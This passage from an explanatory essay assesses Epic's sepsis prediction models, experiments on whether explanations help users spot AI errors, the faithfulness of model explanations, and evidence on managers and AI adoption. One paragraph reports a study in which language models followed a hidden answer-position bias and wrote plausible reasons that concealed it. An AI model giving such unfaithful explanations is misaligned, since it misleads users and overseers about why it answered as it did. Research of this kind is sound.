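*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the model's accuracy came this way. The study scored version 1 three times on 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time discarding more of the model's later predictions.

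| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those that also came before any order suggesting that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of septic stays, at least one such order came before the patient met the criteria. The model's predictions before these orders were no better than chance. Its PPV of 5% was about the same as the prevalence, so a patient with an alert at that stage was about as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

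Some of the drop comes from having less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so its dependence on doctors' decisions probably explains part of the difference between the two drops. Both models had difficulty predicting sepsis before a doctor suspected it.

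### Epic's replies

Epic objected that the 2021 study ignored the analysis and tuning a hospital should do before using the model. The objection is only partly convincing. Raising the alert threshold would have cut false alarms, but the model already missed 67% of sepsis cases and would have missed more. A new threshold cannot change the AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients. Michigan's threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Retraining the model on local data could have improved the ranking, and Epic later advised hospitals to do that.

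Epic also pointed to the 2019 preprint and to customers who reported fewer deaths. Other evidence suggests that the original AUROC was honest under Epic's own definition of sepsis. Cull and colleagues (2023) found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1 when they used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis. Results also varied widely between hospitals, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 in a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

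### Version 2

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires worsening organ function and a suspected infection, shown by orders for a culture and antibiotics. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended in company documents that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

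In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had trained it locally. To compare the sites fairly, they found the score threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | PPV at that score |
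|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The scores in the fourth column do not transfer between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. AUROC alone also does not determine how useful the alerts are. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but Oregon had a higher PPV because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

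Version 1 ran silently on the same patients, and version 2 outperformed it at every site. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%. Version 2's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, version 2's alerts were live during the study, and an alert could have prompted orders that then helped a patient meet the definition of sepsis.

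The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available yet, and excluded patients who became septic in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. That may be too harsh, since clinicians had probably begun to act on many of these cases, but a hospital should not expect the model to help with such patients.

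In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### What counts as sepsis, and what counts as an alert

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of Boston-area hospitals. They trained it locally, ran it in silent mode, and scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

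| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

A vendor could therefore truthfully report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for the same model on the same patients, depending on the definition of sepsis. The definition with the highest AUROC did not have the best PPV. At thresholds chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the PPV was 11.4% for Sepsis-3 and 6.8% for SEP-1. Sepsis was less than half as common under SEP-1.

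Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test and found little or no loss of accuracy when they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. With the Sepsis-3 definition, though, the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate order. Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but perhaps not at every stage.

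Most of these studies give each patient one score for the whole stay, usually the highest before sepsis began or the patient went home. But staff receive alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using version 2 without local training at three hospitals near Boston. When they evaluated the model by stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or six false alarms for each correct one. When they evaluated each prediction separately, allowing eight hours for sepsis to develop, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

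Scoring by stay makes the model look more accurate, partly because most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Dutta and colleagues scored each prediction over the same eight hours and found a much better AUROC of 0.84. Local training may explain some of the gap. The method may also contribute, since Tuttle and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results.

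Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue by muting a patient's alerts after the first one. This reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC by prediction fell to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct.

### Epic's other tools

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent tests, published up to August 2025, of several Epic models. It covered only version 1 of the sepsis model.

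| Tool | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index (unplanned intensive care or death) | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | about 0.62 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools fell short of Epic's reported ranges. They could not run the same comparison for missed appointments, because Epic had published no range.

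The shortfalls are not equally convincing. The readmission shortfall is small, and the two ranges meet at 0.73 when rounded. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, while the third, of people aged 65 or older, found 0.82. The sepsis figure comes from three studies, two of which used data from overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital. Even so, all 11 results pooled for sepsis were below Epic's range.

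The deterioration index roughly matched Epic's figure on average, but results for different hospitals and patient groups ranged from 0.63 to 0.85. Even a buyer who knew Epic's average was accurate would not have known what to expect at its own hospitals.

### What inspection could have caught

A doctor reading the list of inputs for version 1 would have found antibiotics on it and could have guessed that the model would partly follow other doctors' decisions. Epic's development documents would have shown the billing codes and how Epic timed onset. Finding these flaws required no patient data. By Epic's account, customers had access to all of this, yet hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Access does not guarantee that anyone with the right expertise will look, and hospital researchers who did look could not freely publish the details. If Epic had published the inputs and the target in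 2018, outside critics could have raised both problems before most hospitals adopted the model.

Only tests on local data could have shown how much these flaws mattered. Nobody could have worked out by inspecting the weights that the AUROC would be 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another, or that a score of 14 at Michigan would catch the same share of cases as a score of 37 at Emory. The number of false alarms also depends on how common sepsis is among a hospital's patients.

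A local test can repeat the vendor's mistakes. A hospital that tested version 1 against its own billing codes, or counted every prediction up to discharge, could have found an AUROC above 0.8 and concluded that the model worked. To design a better test, its staff needed to know how Epic had defined sepsis and that the model used antibiotics as an input. Epic could have made both facts public while keeping the weights secret.

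### Whether patients did better

No study has yet shown that version 2's better predictions save lives. The 2026 study of four health systems did not test version 2's effect on deaths, and Dutta and colleagues kept its scores hidden from clinicians.

The reports of fewer deaths are mostly comparisons over time. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths fell by 22% at Prisma Health and 7% at Yale. Ochsner (2024), a Louisiana health system, reported that its risk-adjusted sepsis mortality fell by nearly 20% in 2023, which it counted as 112 lives saved. But Ochsner had combined Epic's model with support from virtual nurses and had no control group, so the model's contribution is unknown.

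Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts from version 1, and found that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital were 44% lower afterwards. Dutta and colleagues warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that alerts may lead staff to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 100 of 500 patients diagnosed with sepsis die one year. The next year, 100 die again, but staff also diagnose 150 mild cases in patients who all survive. The death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, even though the number of deaths is the same.

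Better predictions may also fail to help if a hospital has too few staff to respond. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) used Epic scores from 85,160 encounters at NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to show that a model with a higher AUROC can do less good when staff capacity is limited. A team that can check only 20 patients a day needs the top 20 scores to be right, but the AUROC also depends on how well the model ranks low-risk patients.

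The best evidence that alerts can help comes from a randomised trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's emergency department in 2019. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues assigned 598 patients to usual care or to usual care plus the model's warning, which also went to a pharmacist. Patients in the second group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 in the first, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks. The trial tested the warning and the pharmacist together, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the prediction.

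## Whether seeing the reasons improves decisions

Clinicians who used Epic's sepsis model could hover over a score to see what had gone into it. A display like this is an explanation, meaning a stated reason for one recommendation. It might help a doctor notice when the score is wrong, or it might only persuade her to act on the score.

Suppose a tool is right in 80 of every 100 yes/no cases, and its users follow it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They make the right decision in 62 cases, following good advice in 56 and rejecting bad advice in 6. If an explanation makes them follow the tool 80% of the time, still whether it is right or wrong, the total rises to 68. Their decisions have improved, but they are no better at spotting errors. With a tool that was right in only 40 cases, the same change in behaviour would lower the total from 46 to 44.

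An explanation that helped users spot errors would affect how often they follow good advice differently from how often they follow bad advice. If users of the better tool followed 80% of its good advice but only 50% of its bad advice, they would get 74 cases right. To detect this effect, a study has to measure responses to good and bad advice separately.

Explanations do not reliably persuade people either. In the bread-shop experiment, none of the three kinds of explanation reliably raised trust in the tool. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Is It So Hard for AI to Win User Trust?* describes another experiment, which measured trust by how far people moved their estimates after seeing the AI's. Making the AI easier to interpret had no significant effect on that trust.

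### Tapestry's two algorithms

In a field experiment at Tapestry, the American fashion company behind Coach and Kate Spade, staff followed the less readable of two algorithms more often and did better with it. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) report the experiment in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. The staff, called allocators, decided how many of each product to send to each shop, trying to avoid both lost sales and unsold stock.

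For half of the decisions, allocators saw a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that both algorithms made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

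The machine-learning model and the simple average performed about equally well. But when allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more of the machine-learning model's recommendations and made better decisions with it. Overruling the simple average led to more empty shelves, lower sales and less revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They call one cause "overconfident troubleshooting", in which a user rejects a readable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it.

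Suppose a shop sold 12 handbags last week, 6 the week before and 3 the week before that, and the algorithm weights those weeks by 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The weighted average is 8.5, so it recommends sending eight or nine. An allocator can see that the recommendation is mostly due to the 12. She remembers that last week was sunny, decides that the 12 was a fluke, and sends five. She may be right, but she could have found a similar explanation for almost any number. If the machine-learning model had recommended nine, she could not have traced the number to one week's sales, so she would have had fewer grounds for overriding it.

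The other cause was reassurance from peers. Allocators could not question the machine-learning model's reasoning, but they were less uncertain about it because they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of a model being hard to read from the effect of colleagues having worked on it, because the same model had both features. The researchers attribute the result to the combination. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with and without peer involvement for each kind of model. The models also used different information. An allocator who knew that the simple average did not account for a coming promotion had a sensible reason to override it, although overrides did harm overall.

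The machine-learning model was opaque but not an outside vendor's secret, since colleagues whom the allocators knew and respected had seen it being built. A vendor that cited Tapestry to show that users don't need to see inside its product would be ignoring this difference.

A readable model can lead people to interfere less. In a sales forecasting experiment, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), showing people how a forecast worked reduced their adjustments overall. Some participants could also change individual components of the forecast, and they were more likely than the others to leave it entirely alone. They may have realised that they could not improve the forecast, or its complexity may have intimidated them. When people changed individual components, they usually made the forecast worse.

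### A visible formula and too many bathrooms

Tapestry's allocators overruled a readable model too often, but in earlier experiments, people who could read a model corrected it too little when it was badly wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 people predict the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its formula.

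In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw a formula based on two facts about each flat were best at guessing what price the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw no formula, although the model was more accurate than they were. The last two flats had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see the formula corrected these errors less than people who could not.

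To see how the model could go wrong, suppose it adds $1,000 for each square foot and $300,000 for each bathroom. The bathroom figure works for ordinary flats because those with more bathrooms tend to be better in other ways. The formula prices a 700-square-foot flat with one bathroom at $1 million and the same flat with three bathrooms at $1.6 million, though few buyers would pay $600,000 for two extra bathrooms in a small flat. Someone who checks the arithmetic will find it correct and may not stop to think about the flat.

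Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people overlooked the flat's odd layout because the formula gave them too much to take in. In their last experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that the flat was unusual, and among them the difference between people with and without the formula essentially disappeared. A vendor with a secret model could use this remedy, since a warning that a case is unusual reveals very little about the model's weights.

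These participants were members of the public, and an estate agent might have noticed the bathrooms anyway. But the model had at most eight inputs and a formula anyone could follow, so it was about as easy to understand as a useful model can be.

### Following more without catching more errors

In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues counted correct and wrong advice separately. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, advised participants on whether each car was overpriced, and half of the participants also saw its written reasons. Independently of this, half saw two extra verdicts from the model, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications.

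| Added to the display | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Two extra verdicts, when they agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Two extra verdicts, when they disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Written reasons made people follow correct advice more often, while the small change in how often they overrode wrong advice was well within chance. Mishra and colleagues tested whether the effect differed between correct and wrong advice and found no sign that it did, so the results don't show that the reasons helped people to recognise good advice in particular. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, as we would expect if people simply agreed more often with a tool that is usually right.

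The extra verdicts are a clearer case of persuasion. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct. Both verdicts also came from the same model. Participants still seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, and the share of wrong advice they followed rose from 62.5% to 75%. When the verdicts disagreed, displaying them made no difference.

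Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but showing explanations with the predictions helped no more than showing the predictions alone. They also cite an experiment in which "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, could increase trust.

### Looking at the explanation or at the case

Explanations also take up attention. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had 16 hospital staff wear eye-tracking glasses while reviewing suggested changes to a ward's shift plan. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, whose job includes drawing up such plans. Each person reviewed six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

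When the display included reasons, the median share of time people spent looking at the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, and the share they spent on the suggestions and reasons rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. With or without reasons, they accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions and were about equally confident in their decisions.

Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye. A more worrying possibility is that the planners checked less than they should have. The study cannot settle this because it measured how many suggestions people accepted but not whether they were good.

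Telling users how sure a system is may not be a better way to show them when to doubt it. The same planners often misread the shaded bands that marked uncertainty in the staffing forecasts. They were no better at reading the forecasts with the bands than without them, and their average confidence in their decisions was 3.9 out of 7 with the bands and 5.0 without.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they can see the evidence as well as an explanation. They asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system gave a verdict on each claim and was right half the time. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third saw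 only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Participants used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference. They named the documents as a basis for 68% of their decisions. Of those who got no written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that got one. Some people evidently read the explanation instead of the evidence, although others compared the two and caught mistakes in the system's reasoning.

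The 37-point gap between using right and wrong verdicts is much larger than the gap in the used-car experiment, where people followed correct advice 10 to 12 points more often than wrong advice. The comparison is loose because the tasks were very different. Every group in the fact-checking experiment also had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how people would have done without them.

Still, the results fit the idea, which Mishra and colleagues take from Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, that an explanation helps when the user can use it to check the answer. For example, if a scheduling tool suggests a day off because a nurse would otherwise work six days in a row, the planner can count the days. A user can't check a pricing tool's suggestion of €40 when the only reason given is "market conditions".

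A vendor can often provide checkable facts without revealing its model. For instance, a clinician can ask a patient about a high prescriber count without knowing how much it affects the opioid score.

### How an explanation can be untrue to the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its output. Many explanations of complex models come from a second, simpler program built to imitate the model. This program can match the model's outputs closely and still give the wrong reasons for them.

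Suppose a lender's secret model rejects all applicants who moved house in the past year and approves the rest. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 moved recently and 200 are under 25, with 150 people in both groups. The explanation program has no data on house moves, so it produces the rule "reject applicants under 25". This rule matches the model's decisions for the 150 young people who moved and the 750 applicants in neither group, which is 90% of the total. But it gives the wrong reason every time, because the model never uses age. A 24-year-old who has just moved might wait until her next birthday to apply again, when she actually needed to stay at the same address for a year.

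Something like this may have happened with COMPAS, the secret risk score from the Wisconsin sentencing case. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and found that race helped to predict them, even after allowing for factors such as age and criminal history. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that this does not prove COMPAS uses race. If COMPAS uses age in a more complicated way than the simple model allowed for, race could improve that model's predictions even if COMPAS ignores it. Outsiders could not determine whether COMPAS used race while the formula was secret.

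Two methods can also give different explanations of the same output and both be correct. Suppose an alert goes off if a patient has a high temperature or a fast heart rate, and this patient has both. One method changes each input to a normal value in turn to see whether the alert stops. It doesn't stop in either case, so the method reports that neither input mattered. Another method starts with both inputs at normal values, introduces the patient's actual values in each possible order, and credits the input that sets off the alert. Each input does so in one of the two orders, so the method reports that each contributed 50%. A vendor that can choose the method can therefore choose which explanation its users see.

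Language models, by contrast, write their explanations, and a well-written reason may not be the real one. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct option was always labelled A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that did not mention the pattern. Written reasons can persuade people without informing them, partly because a model can argue for a wrong answer about as fluently as for a right one.

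Someone who can run the model can test whether an explanation is faithful. In the lending example, they could change only the applicant's age, from 24 to 40, and see that the model still rejects her. A user who sees only real cases cannot run this test. The counterfactual explanations that European judges suggested in the phone-contract case are therefore informative only if the company runs the altered case through its model.

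### Rudin's case for readable models

Because of these problems, Rudin argued in 2019 that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She reasoned that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. She argues that different methods usually perform about equally well on records made up of meaningful facts, such as age or number of missed payments, once developers have prepared the data carefully. A readable model also helps with that preparation, because developers can see when something in the model looks wrong and correct the data. If many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

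In a comparison on nearly 100 standard datasets, a readable model matched the opaque ones in accuracy on almost 70% of them, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* The same article describes a simple model of loan default whose accuracy was less than 1% below that of an opaque one, and a model using only age and criminal history that predicted arrests as well as COMPAS. In a child-welfare project that MIT News describes, researchers retrained a model using only inputs that screeners could interpret, and it performed almost as well as before.

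But in the same comparison, readable models were less accurate on about 30% of the datasets. Opaque models also have a clear advantage with images, audio and video. If an opaque model read 10,000 scans with 94% accuracy and the best readable model managed 91%, choosing the readable one would mean 300 more wrong readings, and a clear formula would do little for a patient whose tumour was missed. Even a loss of one percentage point means 10,000 more wrong decisions in a million.

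Deciding what counts as readable is also difficult. INSEAD Knowledge puts the limit at about seven rules, which excludes many simple statistical models. Epic's first sepsis model was a logistic regression, one of the most readable types of model, and it performed badly in several hospitals.

In the experiments on flats and handbags, users made worse decisions with models they could read. This counts against readable models as a way to help users with individual cases. It weakens the rest of Rudin's argument much less, because that part is about developers and outside experts finding faults before anyone relies on the model, which none of these experiments tested.

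Readable models can also threaten a vendor's business, because a competitor who sees a model with seven rules can copy it in an afternoon. A vendor therefore has more reason to keep a simple model secret than a complex one. But Rudin's argument weakens one common defence of secrecy, that disclosure would be pointless because nobody could understand the model. A vendor cannot use that defence if a readable model would have worked as well.

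### What an expert can find

An explanation of a recommendation shows a user which facts about a particular patient or borrower affected it. Even a detailed explanation doesn't show what the model was built to predict, whose records it was trained on, or which inputs will be missing or mean something different at a new site. An expert who inspects the model can ask about these things.

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk came from a 1990s project that shows how readable rules can expose errors. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, which nobody could read, but the researchers had also used a program that learned readable rules from the same records. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying, which doctors could see was wrong and dangerous. The team decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned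 the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had spotted.

A doctor who saw the same reason beside one patient's score might also have objected, but only if that patient had asthma and the doctor had time to read it. Even if she had overridden that score, the model would have made the same mistake with the next patient who had asthma. An expert who finds the fault before a hospital installs the model can have the vendor fix it for everyone.

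Some faults look like good reasons when users see them one case at a time. If a doctor saw her own antibiotic order among the reasons for a high score from Epic's first sepsis model, she would probably find it sensible. She might then become more confident that the patient had sepsis, although the order reflected only her own suspicion.

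## What managers do to adoption: sponsorship, mandates and the right to override

Most users hear about a system from its sponsor, the manager who backs it inside the organisation, and never meet an expert who has inspected it. Users who can read the model can check the sponsor's claims, but if the vendor keeps it secret, they can only judge the sponsor until results arrive. At Tapestry, allocators had good grounds for confidence because colleagues they respected had helped to build and test the model. A sponsor who has seen only a vendor's sales presentation can sound as confident as someone who helped to build the system.

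The sponsor also influences who takes the blame for a bad outcome. Suppose a loan officer thinks there is a probability q that a yes/no recommendation is wrong. If she follows it and it is wrong, she suffers an amount of blame F. If she overrides it and it was right, she suffers O. Her expected blame is qF for following and (1 − q)O for overriding, so overriding is safer for her only if

q > O/(O + F).

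| What the sponsor does | F | O | The officer overrides if she thinks the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blames both mistakes equally | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Mostly excuses people who followed the system | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Mostly excuses people who used their own judgement | 4 | 1 | 20% |

Under the second policy, an officer who is 70% sure that a recommendation is wrong will still follow it. She has done her own checking and is protecting herself from blame, though her behavior might look like automation bias. The override rate therefore partly reflects the sponsor's policy on blame, so a low rate that a vendor quotes as proof of quality may be a result of how its customers' managers treat overrides.

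### A clear strategy and more frequent use

The largest recent body of evidence on managers and AI comes from the polling company Gallup. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses its surveys of more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. Over that period, the share who used AI at work at least a few times a week rose from 9.7% to 27.4%. Employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to be frequent users than demographically similar employees who did not.

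Employees who had recently received meaningful feedback were also more likely to report a clear strategy. Makridis suggests that people infer the strategy more from their managers' daily behavior than from formal announcements.

In Makridis's model of adoption, a worker weighs the gain from using AI against the downsides of trying it, including the risk that an early mistake will damage their career. Suppose the gain from using AI for a fraction *a* of one's tasks is *ga*, and the downside is *a*²/(2*s*), where *s* measures how safe it is to make mistakes. The worker does best by choosing *a* = *gs*. If *g* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.4, the worker uses AI for 20% of tasks. If workers believe a manager's promise not to punish honest mistakes, and *s* doubles as a result, use doubles to 40% without any change to the tool.

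The survey fits this model but cannot show that a clear strategy causes people to use AI more. The 27-point gap is between different groups of people, who may differ in other ways. Respondents also reported both their own AI use and their employer's strategy, and frequent users may pay more attention to what their employer says about AI. The type of work could also explain much of the gap. About 60% of employees in technology used AI frequently in early 2026, compared with about 15% in hospitality and travel. Suppose two equally large groups had those rates of use, and 80% of the technology workers but only 20% of the hospitality workers reported a clear strategy. Even if strategy had no effect on anyone, 51% of the people who reported one would be frequent users, compared with 24% of the rest, which is also a 27-point gap. Real workplaces are probably not divided so sharply, but some of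 the gap could easily arise this way.

Makridis also followed the same people over time, which is a stronger design, but mainly to study engagement, burnout and similar outcomes. The survey defined AI broadly as a computer doing or enhancing a task that a person normally performs, so drafting emails with a chatbot counts as much as following a pricing tool. It also measured how often people used AI, which is weak evidence of whether they relied on it well. *Understanding AI Adoption in Organizations* (Yalcinkaya and Bidwell, 2026), a review of 197 articles, likewise warns that an organisation can adopt a tool without its staff making meaningful use of it.

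### Three weeks of forced use

*How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, by Cao, Hu, Sun and Zhang, reports a field experiment that gives much better evidence about cause. Salespeople at an online education company in China booked trial lessons for leads, who were prospective students aged 4 to 15. For each lead, a salesperson could pick a teacher from a list or click a button to let an algorithm choose. In the months before the experiment, salespeople used the algorithm for only about a fifth of bookings, and often for leads who were unlikely to buy a course.

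In May 2019 the company divided 171 salespeople into three groups for three weeks. In one group, 59 people had to use the algorithm for every booking, and their screens no longer showed a list of teachers. Another 53 had to choose teachers themselves, and the remaining 59 could do either. Xinyu Cao said in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that the aim was originally only to evaluate the tool fairly, and that the lasting effect on the staff was a surprise.

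In the month after the experiment, when everyone could choose freely again, the earlier forced use raised the share of bookings made with the algorithm by 15.8 percentage points compared with the group that had always been free to choose, an increase of about three-quarters over the earlier level.

Salespeople tried the tool mainly on weak leads, which made it look worse than it was. Suppose that 20% of good leads and 5% of weak leads buy a course, whether the tool or a salesperson chooses the teacher. The salespeople have 500 leads of each kind and use the tool for 180 weak leads and 20 good ones. Then 6.5% of the tool's leads buy a course, compared with 14% of the salespeople's, even though the tool is exactly as good at choosing teachers.

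| Who chose the teacher | Good leads | Weak leads | Sales | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, by choice | 20 | 180 | 4 + 9 = 13 | 6.5% |
| Salespeople | 480 | 320 | 96 + 16 = 112 | 14% |
| Tool, for every lead | 500 | 500 | 100 + 25 = 125 | 12.5% |

The tool appears to be less than half as good as the salespeople. This would make them more reluctant to use it for good leads, which would make its record look even worse. Even a tool 20% better than the salespeople would succeed with only 7.8% of these leads. If they have to use the tool for every lead, they sell 125 courses, the same as before (13 + 112), and can see that using it has not reduced their sales.

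In principle, they could discover this without a mandate by comparing results for leads of similar quality. But they used the tool for only 20 good leads and made four sales, and with so few cases, they could easily have made two or seven by chance.

### Learning from results, and from luck

Cao and colleagues found evidence that salespeople under the mandate had learned from their results rather than just formed a habit. Those whose conversion rate (the share of bookings that led to a purchase) had risen most during the experiment used the algorithm most afterwards, and used it more for good leads. A habit would have affected everyone in much the same way. In the group that was free to choose, a better conversion rate did not lead to more use of the algorithm.

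The salespeople seem to have judged the tool partly by luck. According to the appendices of Cao and colleagues' paper, average conversion rates rose by about 1.6 points in both the forced and free groups, so the algorithm was probably not the main reason for the rise. Each person in the forced group made only about 70 bookings. The company kept its conversion rate confidential, but if it was 5%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.6 points over 70 bookings. Changes in the forced group varied by about that much. Salespeople may therefore have credited or blamed the tool for three weeks of good or bad luck. The company could have corrected these impressions by showing everyone the combined results of the group's 4,118 bookings.

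The mandate worked in this case because the tool was about as good as the salespeople. After adjusting for differences between leads and workers, the forced group's conversion rate rose by 0.3 percentage points more than the free group's, with a margin of error of about one point. If a tool sold only half as many courses, forcing salespeople to use it in the example above would lose about 62 sales per 1,000 leads, and they would rightly avoid it afterwards. A hospital that forced doctors to follow a bad tool would harm patients while the doctors learned to avoid it.

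These salespeople also got quick, clear results to learn from, since the researchers counted any purchase within 17 days. By contrast, a three-week mandate for mortgage decisions would end years before most defaults. Thirty of the 171 salespeople left during the experiment, but the mandate does not seem to have driven them out, since the forced and free groups lost people at almost the same rate.

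### Managers who overruled a hiring test

A mandate suspends the right to override. Whether users should have that right permanently depends on how they use it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms hiring for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. A vendor tested the applicants online, and its proprietary algorithm scored each one green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged their recruiting managers to consider the scores but let them hire whom they liked.

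The test contained useful information. After firms introduced it, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This matters in jobs where the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends the first weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over one with a better colour, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over two greens, which makes two exceptions. Hiring four yellows over five greens would have made 20, so the exception rate is 10%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

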